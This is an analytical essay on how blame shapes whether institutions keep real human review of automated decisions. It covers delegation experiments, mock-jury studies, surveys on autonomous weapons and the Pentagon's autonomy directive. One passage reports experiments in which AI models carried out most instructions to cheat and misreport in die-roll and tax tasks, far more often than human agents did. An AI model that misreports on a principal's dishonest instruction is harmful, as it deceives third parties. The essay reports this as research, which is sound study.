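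An accountability sink can include many people. In April 1999, a flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport without import papers. Staff couldn't forward them to the customer in Athens or send them back, and on the orders of a Dutch government department they put all 440 through an industrial shredder. In Davies's account, quoted in the 250bpm blog post *Accountability sinks*, the only safeguard was a vague hope that the workers would disobey if the result looked grotesque enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. Someone who approves a machine's recommendations all day is in much the same position.

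Davies set out to condemn these arrangements and then partly changed his mind. He told Salon that a modern economy cannot run if people must take personal responsibility for every decision, and that we want judges to follow written law rather than their own prejudices. Letting a machine decide alone is therefore not always a way to dodge blame, but it can be used that way. AIhub complains that if an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, the phrase "autonomous behavior" seems to explain the failure without naming the people who gave the agent permission to do it.

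### A manager with 1,000 decisions

Whether an institution that fears blame keeps a human therefore depends on how people react to a missing human, and on what the human costs. An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. A manager at an insurance company has 1,000 claims to settle, and software recommends an answer to each. The manager can choose between three arrangements:

- **Real human decision:** costs 10 units of staff time per claim and leaves 20 errors.
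- **Nominal approval:** costs 1 unit per claim and leaves 30 errors.
- **Machine alone:** costs nothing and leaves 30 errors.

The example assumes that nominal approval catches no errors. This is pessimistic but not absurd, since Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

We can measure blame in the same units as staff time, so that the manager would spend 20 units of staff time to avoid 20 units of blame. Suppose each error brings the manager 20 units of blame if any human signed and 100 if nobody did. The gap is plausible because a signer takes some of the blame. In experiments in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, people blamed a decision-maker less for acting through an intermediary, even a powerless one. The table gives the manager's total staff time and blame under this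 assumption and two others.

| Arrangement | 20 per error if a human signed, 100 if not | 20 per error if a human signed, 10 if not | 1,200 per error in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real human decision | 10,400 | 10,400 | 34,000 |
| Nominal approval | 1,600 | 1,600 | 37,000 |
| Machine alone | 3,000 | 300 | 36,000 |

In the first column, nominal approval is the manager's best option. The signatures cost 1,000 units and save the manager 2,400 units of blame, but they prevent no errors. If anger about missing humans raised the blame for an unsigned error from 100 units to 10,000, the manager would certainly avoid using the machine alone, but would still choose nominal approval over a real decision, because both bring 20 units of blame per error.

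In the second column, a supplier or insurer has agreed to take most of the blame for the machine's errors, leaving the manager with 10 units per error. A law that moved liability could have the same effect. The total for the machine alone is now 300 units, the lowest in the column, although the software is no better than before.

In the third column, people blame the manager for the error itself, regardless of who or what made it. The signature now adds 1,000 units to the manager's burden without reducing the blame. Compared with the machine alone, a real decision adds 10,000 units but prevents ten errors, so it is better for the manager only if each error brings more than 1,000 units of blame. At 100 units per error, the manager's total burden would be 3,000 units with the machine alone and 12,000 with a real decision.

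Blaming managers for not having a human involved leads them to add someone who only signs off, while blaming them heavily for the error itself can lead them to give a human real control. The blame also has to be likely. If only one error in 100 comes to light, the manager must expect a penalty of more than 100,000 units for that error before real review is worthwhile.

Exposing nominal approval might not restore real control either. Suppose journalists learn to recognise it, and the manager gets 100 units of blame for each nominally approved error, the same as for an unsigned one. Nominal approval then totals 4,000 units, so the manager switches to the machine alone, which totals 3,000. For a real decision to have the lowest total, the blame for both kinds of error would have to rise to about 350 units each. That is well below 1,000, because a manager who pays for real review still gets only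 20 units of blame for each remaining error. But this works only if outsiders can tell real review from nominal approval.

Part of the manager's saving in the first column also comes from shifting blame to the signers. If each error causes 100 units of blame in total, the signers take 80 of them, or 2,400 units over the 30 errors. If they understood this and demanded that much extra pay, nominal approval would cost the manager 4,000 units, more than using the machine alone. Nominal approval is therefore most attractive where the signers are junior, unaware of the risk or unable to refuse. Elish and Hwang suggest that pilots take the blame partly because they have less power than airlines and manufacturers.

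### What the example leaves out

In war, the fast combat and enemy jamming that Sparrow pointed to make it harder to leave decisions to a human. Competition has a similar effect in business, since an insurer that pays for real human review may lose customers to a cheaper one that doesn't. Both pressures make militaries and companies more likely to remove the human, even if the blame they would face stays the same.

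Conscience has the opposite effect, because a manager who minds wronging people minds it equally whether or not somebody signed off. It therefore acts like blame for the error itself. In the first column, a manager who privately weighed each error at more than 880 units would choose real review even without pressure from courts or newspapers.

The manager also has to treat every claim alike, which real managers rarely do. If the software could pick out 100 risky claims containing all ten errors a careful reviewer would catch, the manager could pay for real review of those claims and leave the rest to the software. If blame were equal in every case, this would be worthwhile once the blame per error exceeded only 100 units.

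Officers might also leave the machine unused if they expected blame only for acting. Chomanski quotes two international lawyers who complained, 20 years after the Srebrenica massacre, that United Nations peacekeepers still feared being penalized for acting rather than for failing to act.

Heavy blame can also lead people to hide errors, which the example treats as impossible. In 1991 a controller at Los Angeles airport cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway, and 35 people died. She went back to the tower to tell her supervisor which plane she thought the jet had hit, and later testified openly. Nobody punished her. 250bpm argues that punishing her would have made other controllers less willing to take responsibility, while her honesty helped investigators find faults in the wider system. Accepting blame may even benefit the person who accepts it. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*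 (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

### What we should expect to find

If the example is roughly right, we would expect rules that require a human but don't specify the time, information or authority that person must have to produce quick approvals and few refusals, including when the software is wrong. Real review would be most common where one error could ruin whoever designed the process, or where there are only a few risky cases to check. After accidents, the people who signed off would face worse consequences than the people who decided how much time they had for review.

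Organisations are also likely to remove human reviewers when a supplier or insurer takes over the cost of errors, or a law shifts it elsewhere, even if the machine has not changed. More accurate machines should have a similar effect. Suppose the software made only three errors in 1,000 claims and a careful reviewer caught one of them. If blame were equal in every case, real review would be worth paying for only if each error cost more than 10,000 units. At the first column's rates, even the signature would no longer be worth its cost once the software made 12 errors or fewer. However, each error might shock the public more as errors became rarer, which would slow the removal of reviewers.

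The example would be less convincing if generals often lost their jobs over errors that a subordinate had approved, because the subordinate's signature would then be giving them little protection. It would also be less convincing if an army that rarely punished anyone still gave its officers the time and authority to refuse a strike, and they used it, because fear of punishment could not explain that.

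## Experiments and surveys on blame, delegation and checking

The insurance example relies on the assumption that people blame a manager much less for an error if somebody else signed for it. Experimenters can test this by letting volunteers delegate a decision and then letting the people it hurts choose whom to punish.

### Delegating to a person, a die or a machine

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, ran an experiment with students in Zurich. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One student, the decider, could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair split of nine each for the decider and a deputy and one each for the other two. The decider could instead make the deputy choose. Afterwards, one of the two students who stood to lose could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

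Deciders who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the deputy chose the unfair division, deciders lost 1.31 points and the deputy lost 3.96. Delegating therefore cut the decider's punishment by about 70%, even though the decider made the same profit and could have guaranteed a fair result.

Deciders behaved as if they expected this. When somebody could punish them, 56% delegated, compared with 17% when nobody could. Delegating also earned the most, with an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the victims did not learn to punish delegators more.

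The threat of punishment thus made people less willing to decide for themselves, the opposite of what we would expect if accountability pressure kept people in control. But it still protected the victims, because many deciders and most deputies chose fairly. With delegation allowed, the share of groups that ended up with the fair division rose from 20% without punishment to 61% with it.

Bartling and Fischbacher use a simple measure of responsibility to explain who gets punished. People are responsible in proportion to how much their choice raises the probability that the group ends up with the unfair division. Based on how often the students chose each option, this probability is about 39% before anyone acts. Delegating raises it to 40%, because four in ten deputies chose unfairly, and the deputy's unfair choice then raises it to 100%. Almost all the responsibility therefore falls on the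 deputy. The measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal payoffs or bad intentions, but the victims punished delegators more than these figures imply, giving them about a quarter of the pair's total punishment.

In a version of the experiment closer to automation, the decider could delegate to a computerised die instead of a deputy. The die chose the unfair division 40% of the time. Deciders lost 2.98 points if the die chose unfairly, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair division themselves. Delegating to the die thus reduced their punishment by about 36%, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a human deputy. If people treated an autonomous weapon like the die, its user would still get nearly two-thirds as much blame as someone who made the decision directly.

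People expect software, unlike a die, to get things right. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) asked 149 people at a German university to solve ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For 76 of them the agent was another person, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros.

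Participants were forgiving and on average added money even after a failure. In the algorithm group, they gave the chooser 8.53 units when the chooser's own answer had failed and 12.96 when the algorithm's had. In the group with human agents, the corresponding figures were 7.29 and 8.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

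The evidence for this comparison is weak. The gap in the algorithm group was worth 44 euro cents and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not test whether it was larger than the gap in the human group. Comparing the 12.96 units after an algorithm failed directly with the 8.26 after a human agent failed gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a difference that large would often arise by chance. Participants also did not take advantage of any leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, not a significant difference, and those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

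Another difference between the two experiments is that the Zurich victims were punishing greed, while the German participants were reacting to an honest mistake that gained the chooser nothing. A wrongful strike by a well-tested weapon is more like the mistake, so a commander should not count on the 70% reduction that deciders got in Zurich.

Eng and Yam write in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people will punish a machine that causes harm, but feel less satisfied that justice has been done than when they punish a human. Some may then look for a person to punish as well.

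People can behave differently when they delegate, even if nobody will punish them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. In the first experiment, with 597 American participants, 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 50% when they picked one of three example datasets to train it, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Figures were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

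Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out what they want. This is plausible, and it would also apply to a manager who sets a target and doesn't ask how the software meets it. But the 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking it.

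The finding about the agents is stronger. In later experiments, people wrote plain-language instructions for both human and AI agents. They asked the AI to cheat no more than the human in the die task, and only slightly more in a tax game (declaring 83% of income rather than 85%). But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 60% of them in the tax game and 95% in the die task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and they complied with requests to cheat much less often when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting.

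These experiments measured dishonesty rather than blame, but they show that an institution that removes people can lose workers who would refuse a bad order. Many of the human agents disobeyed dishonest orders even though it left them worse off, whereas Davies thought it unrealistic to expect workers who follow orders all day to disobey a terrible one.

### Sharing control with a machine

A person who approves a machine's recommendations shares the decision with it. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) used hypothetical car crashes that killed a pedestrian to study shared control. One driver steered while a second monitored and could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

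When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver far more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the monitor doing nothing, people blamed the human more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points among 786 Americans recruited online, 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper reports of the crash, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. People blamed the human more in all three samples, which supports Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, but the gap was very small in the sample that best represents the public.

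A company deciding whether to keep a human has more reason to care about how much the human reduces the company's own blame. In the second study, participants gave the car or its maker an average blame rating of 75.6 when a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian. The rating was 59.5 (21% lower) if a human was monitoring the machine, and 48.5 (36% lower) if a human was driving and the machine was monitoring.

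The insurance example assumed a larger reduction of 80%, from 100 units of blame per error to 20. With a 21% reduction, a human signature would save the manager about 640 units of blame over 30 errors, less than the 1,000-unit burden of the signatures. With a 36% reduction, it would save about 1,075 units, barely enough to be worthwhile. Blame ratings do not translate directly into lawsuits or lost jobs, and the cars' human monitors had a chance to intervene that a nominal approver might lack. Still, these figures suggest that nominal approval appeals to institutions mainly where errors are very damaging or the burden of signatures is very small.

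Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers if a human was also at fault, and that carmakers will then have less reason to improve their designs. They acknowledge that participants knew the crashes were invented, whereas people who hear about a real crash also encounter upsetting details and other people's opinions.

### Overruling the machine

Mock-jury studies of radiologists examine how much people blame the reviewer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

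The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had given the correct answer, and at most slightly less harshly when it had made the same mistake. When participants learned how often the AI was wrong to call a scan clear, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the version where both had missed the bleeding. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to think of AI as infallible until someone tells them its error rate.

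How radiologists use the AI also affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up, published in March 2026, with 282 participants and the same missed brain bleed. The AI had flagged the scan as abnormal. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's answer.

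A first reading without the AI's answer is a sensible safeguard because it lets the radiologist form an independent view. In this case it made no difference to the patient, but participants still blamed the radiologist less because they were giving credit for visible effort. A hospital could respond to this finding by giving radiologists time for a proper second look, or by adding a hurried one that looks the same in the records.

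Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, thinks the risk of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that unnecessary scans and tests then burden patients. If so, accountability pressure may keep the radiologist in the job while making their judgement less independent. But neither study observed radiologists at work, and AJMC (2026), a medical news site, cautions that the follow-up cannot predict the outcomes of real cases. It adds that it is unknown whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

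*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants found accepting unusual advice about as reasonable as rejecting it, although legal scholars had warned that accepting it would increase doctors' liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated their agreement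 that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

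Every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Among American adults, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for both doses when the AI agreed. For the non-standard dose, the difference was largest among German doctors, at about 0.8 points. Some of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance, such as the 0.07 points among German adults for the non-standard dose.

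A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to go along with the AI, especially when departing from usual practice. The effect is modest, because even the doctor who ignored the AI and gave a non-standard dose scored above the midpoint of the scale. Applying these results directly to officers approving air strikes would also be risky, because a patient's family and a hospital's lawyers can compare the doctor's decision with the AI's advice, whereas the family of someone killed in a strike may never learn that software was involved.

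### Whether accountable people check machines

The mock-jury studies measure how outsiders judge a reviewer but do not show whether a reviewer who expects to be judged checks more carefully. Psychologists began to study this in the 1990s, mostly with simulated flying. They distinguished two errors that come from automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

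*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in two groups of participants and reported benefits among those who felt accountable. In a larger study in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick varied what participants had to answer for. People made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not help in the same way.

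This distinction matters for people who approve a machine's recommendations. An insurer might hold its reviewers accountable for how many claims they settle in a day, or an army its officers for how quickly they act on a target. Both would be applying pressure, but not the kind that reduced errors in the experiment. Participants could also consult other instruments, whereas someone who sees only the machine's conclusion has nothing to check it against, however worried they are about being wrong.

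The results were weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 commercial pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits where the automation sometimes failed or gave false information. Telling some pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

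One explanation is that pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. A study with so few pilots could also have missed a moderate effect. The link between feeling accountable and double-checking is harder to interpret, because careful pilots may be more inclined to do both. If a sense of accountability makes pilots more careful, that sense may come from years of training and professional pride, which an employer cannot create with a new rule about who signs.

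There is little evidence for the widespread assumption that accountability pressure keeps humans in control of autonomous systems. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins observes that most accountability research concerns dealings between people, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to people working with automation.

Studies with larger samples have focused on what people know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) starts from two findings that seem to conflict. People often trust automation too much, but they become more wary of algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. To see who does which, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting. Some received help from an AI and others from a human.

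People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their own competence. Task difficulty, participants' general trust in AI, and whether the instructions described the human or AI helper as highly competent also affected the results.

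These findings suggest that a short course on AI could make a reviewer worse at catching an AI's mistakes, if it gave them confidence without much understanding. They do not show whether fear of blame would correct this, because the main comparisons were about knowledge and trust. The participants were also members of the public, whereas an officer who has trained for years on one system may know its weaknesses well, or may have seen it succeed so often that they have stopped looking for them.

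The psychology experiments and the mock-jury studies suggest different effects of accountability, but their findings are compatible. The participants in the 2000 study knew that the experimenters could tell whether their decisions were right, so careful checking was the best way to look good. A radiologist also has to consider how a missed diagnosis would look to a jury that knows what the AI recommended. The radiologist may check the scan carefully, conclude that the AI is wrong, and still follow it. Accountability for accuracy gives people a reason to check, but it can also give them a reason to ignore what they find if others see disagreeing with the machine as careless.

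### Reasons for opposing autonomous weapons

If many people opposed autonomous weapons because no one would answer for the deaths they cause, politicians might keep humans in control to avoid offending them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether the lack of anyone to punish explains why so many people find military robots morally odious. Matthias and Sparrow argued about what people ought to think, but surveys can test whether the public actually thinks this way.

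In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries at the end of 2020, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Of these opponents, 66% said they were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said they were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable.

The poll shows that accountability is a common concern, but not that it is decisive. Respondents could give several reasons, so many of those who worried about accountability probably also thought it wrong for a machine to kill. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding concern when a pollster suggests it, even if it had nothing to do with their original reaction. Pollsters could test this better by telling a random half of respondents that a named commander would be legally responsible for the weapon's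 errors, and comparing how many in each half opposed the weapon.

The public may not believe there is an accountability gap. In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that when autonomous weapons were used, people held political and military leaders responsible, along with the weapons' designers and programmers. Political blame could therefore restrain leaders even where no one can be convicted of a crime. But it would give them no particular reason to insist on human approval if they expected a machine to cause fewer disasters.

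Opposition to autonomous weapons also seems to depend on military circumstances. Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more supportive of developing them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Neither condition makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a wrongful strike, so for at least some people, a military advantage outweighs worries about accountability.

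Officers' opinions are more relevant than the public's to how armed forces will use these weapons. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed American officers about military uses of AI. He found that they trusted the technology more when it was non-lethal, precise and subject to human oversight. The officers seem to support keeping humans in control, though possibly for reasons unrelated to blame. Trust is also different from blame, since officers might trust a weapon even if they could be held responsible for what it does.

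Most participants in these studies had little at stake. A student in Zurich risked losing about 20 francs, and a mock juror risked nothing. The officers are closer to real decisions, and some may later command units or advise on which weapons to buy, but a questionnaire doesn't put them under pressure from a superior or an enemy. A more informative experiment would give officers identical descriptions of a weapon, vary only who would face an inquiry after a wrongful strike, and ask them to write the rules for its use. Their rules would show whether the prospect of blame led them to require a veto with enough time to use it, a subordinate's signature, or no human approval.

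## What written rules on weapon autonomy require, and why

Officials have been writing rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and the wording gives clues to what worried them. A ministry that mainly feared blame would want a named person to answer for each attack and a record of that person's approval. One that mainly feared malfunctions would want tests, limits on where the weapon can go and a way to stop it. One that feared starting a war by accident would write its strictest rules for the weapons most likely to start one, and one that mainly wanted an advantage over its enemies would leave itself plenty of exceptions.

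These signs overlap, because a minister who insisted on thorough tests can also cite them in their own defence after a disaster. It therefore helps to know how the drafters explained their choices, although officials have an interest in sounding careful.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz, whose office later rewrote the directive, called it in many ways the first such policy in the world, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). The rewritten version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the original's central rule that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

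This is much looser than a requirement for a human in the loop, because it governs what the design must allow and does not require anyone to approve an attack. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Research Service adds that human judgment over the use of force means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. The commander who sent a drone to search farmland for missile launchers would have exercised that judgment before the drone found the milk tanker.

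The directive permits both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons and classifies them by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy one launcher that an operator has identified is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any launcher it finds is autonomous.

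Most of its requirements are about engineering and training. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who try to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand its controls, and lawyers must review it. These rules would make an attack on the milk tanker less likely, but they would not require a person to look at the tanker before the weapon attacked.

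Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The exemptions from this requirement are wide.

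| Weapon | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that an operator has selected | No |
| Gun that automatically shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship, while an operator can stop it | No |
| The same gun protecting a crewless vessel | No, under an exemption added in 2023 |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any missile launcher and destroys it | Yes, twice |
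| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers and kills them | Yes, twice |

The exemption for crewless vehicles may be broader than it looks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told the news site Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval, as long as the cannon attacked equipment and not people. Attacks on equipment could still kill people, since enemy tanks usually have crews inside.

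The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover early research, prototypes or field experiments, and that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also excludes mines and cyber weapons, even though the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons.

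The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The 2023 version also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which hold personnel responsible for how they develop and use it. A commander can meet these requirements without seeing the target, so the directive keeps a person answerable for the weapon but does not require a person to choose whom it attacks.

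### The stated aim and Carter's press conference

The directive aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The term covers attacks on friendly aircraft, neutral warships and villages, so it combines concerns about troop safety, civilian safety and escalation. A Council on Foreign Relations article emphasises escalation, describing the aim as reducing accidents, including those that could lead to unintended conflict.

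The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible risk, which an army could achieve by never attacking. This standard is close to Simpson and Müller's tolerance level for weapons, with the Pentagon deciding what is tolerable.

The directive's stated aim does not include accountability, but Carter had it in mind. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) recalls that when he conceived the directive, he imagined facing news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed innocent bystanders. Reporters would ask who was responsible, and he would answer, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He thought people would rightly find this answer unacceptable and immoral.

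A senior official thus expected public blame for a machine's mistake and had it in mind when he made the policy, as the claim about accountability pressure predicts. But the policy did not require a human in the loop. Carter writes that the directive avoids the phrase "man in the loop" because such a requirement would be technically ignorant and "utterly infeasible". In his view, these machines are meant to act faster and more accurately than people, often without any contact with them. He wanted more practical forms of human judgment.

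In the essay, Carter recommends making ethics a design requirement, auditing the data, and having several equally qualified people check the work. He thinks these steps would reduce errors and some of the blame that falls on a system's makers when errors happen. He argues that occasional tragic outcomes are defensible if the makers have used these methods with care. Carter would then have had a better answer for the cameras, that his department had tested the weapon properly. Fear of blame seems to have led him to demand careful decisions before a weapon reached the battlefield, but not at the moment of attack.

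Carter published this memory ten years after the event, and it makes him look conscientious. He also says he used to assure people that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force, although the directive sets out how to approve autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, says in C4ISRNet's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive sets out a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle the department's overall policy on autonomy.

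Pentagon rules require the department to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years, and Horowitz told Breaking Defense that this timetable prompted the release of the 2023 revision. He described the changes as relatively minor.

### Whether the review has stopped anything

The Pentagon is not publicly known to have refused any weapon at the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had needed the review, and in 2022 Horowitz confirmed that this was still true. Officials then stopped answering the question. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that one senior expert said the process had started but the details were classified, while a spokesperson repeatedly declined to comment on any particular weapon.

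The directive's most demanding safeguard, the review, went unused for its first decade. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The review could still have discouraged people from proposing such a weapon, especially as many Pentagon staff wrongly believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden. Scharre said the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, which would also put people off.

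If the earlier version discouraged autonomous weapons, the 2023 version removed some of that discouragement by adding a flowchart and a working group to advise the armed services. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it was "not a policy of self-restraint", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, ethics, law and security.

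Congress has since required the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for the 2026 financial year added notification of waivers. The committees may therefore know about weapons that the public does not. These reporting requirements put some political pressure on the officials who approve weapons, but impose no duties on the operators who use them.

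Officials still describe the policy as stricter than it is. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, June 2026) quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human input. The official adds that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". An operator could therefore be held responsible on the basis of control that the written policy does not guarantee.

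### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The stated reason is the rapid development of AI. The update must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's wider policy of speeding up AI adoption and removing unnecessary barriers to its use.

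The memorandum's most prominent motive is for the United States to keep a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". It says earlier administrations burdened the armed forces with bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Safety is another motive, since the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But the memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a human on the loop than to having one approve each attack.

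The memorandum's "Accountability" section prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for the Constitution and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". The section does not address mistaken killing, such as a drone strike on a milk tanker abroad. Like most such documents, the memorandum also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

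Horowitz reads the memorandum more generously. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he welcomes its emphasis on a human chain of command, with commanders responsible for making sure that people use AI appropriately. The memorandum's introduction supports this reading, because it praises an unbroken chain of command and accountability, but the clause that imposes duties is narrower. Horowitz also doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and he wants Congress to keep watching.

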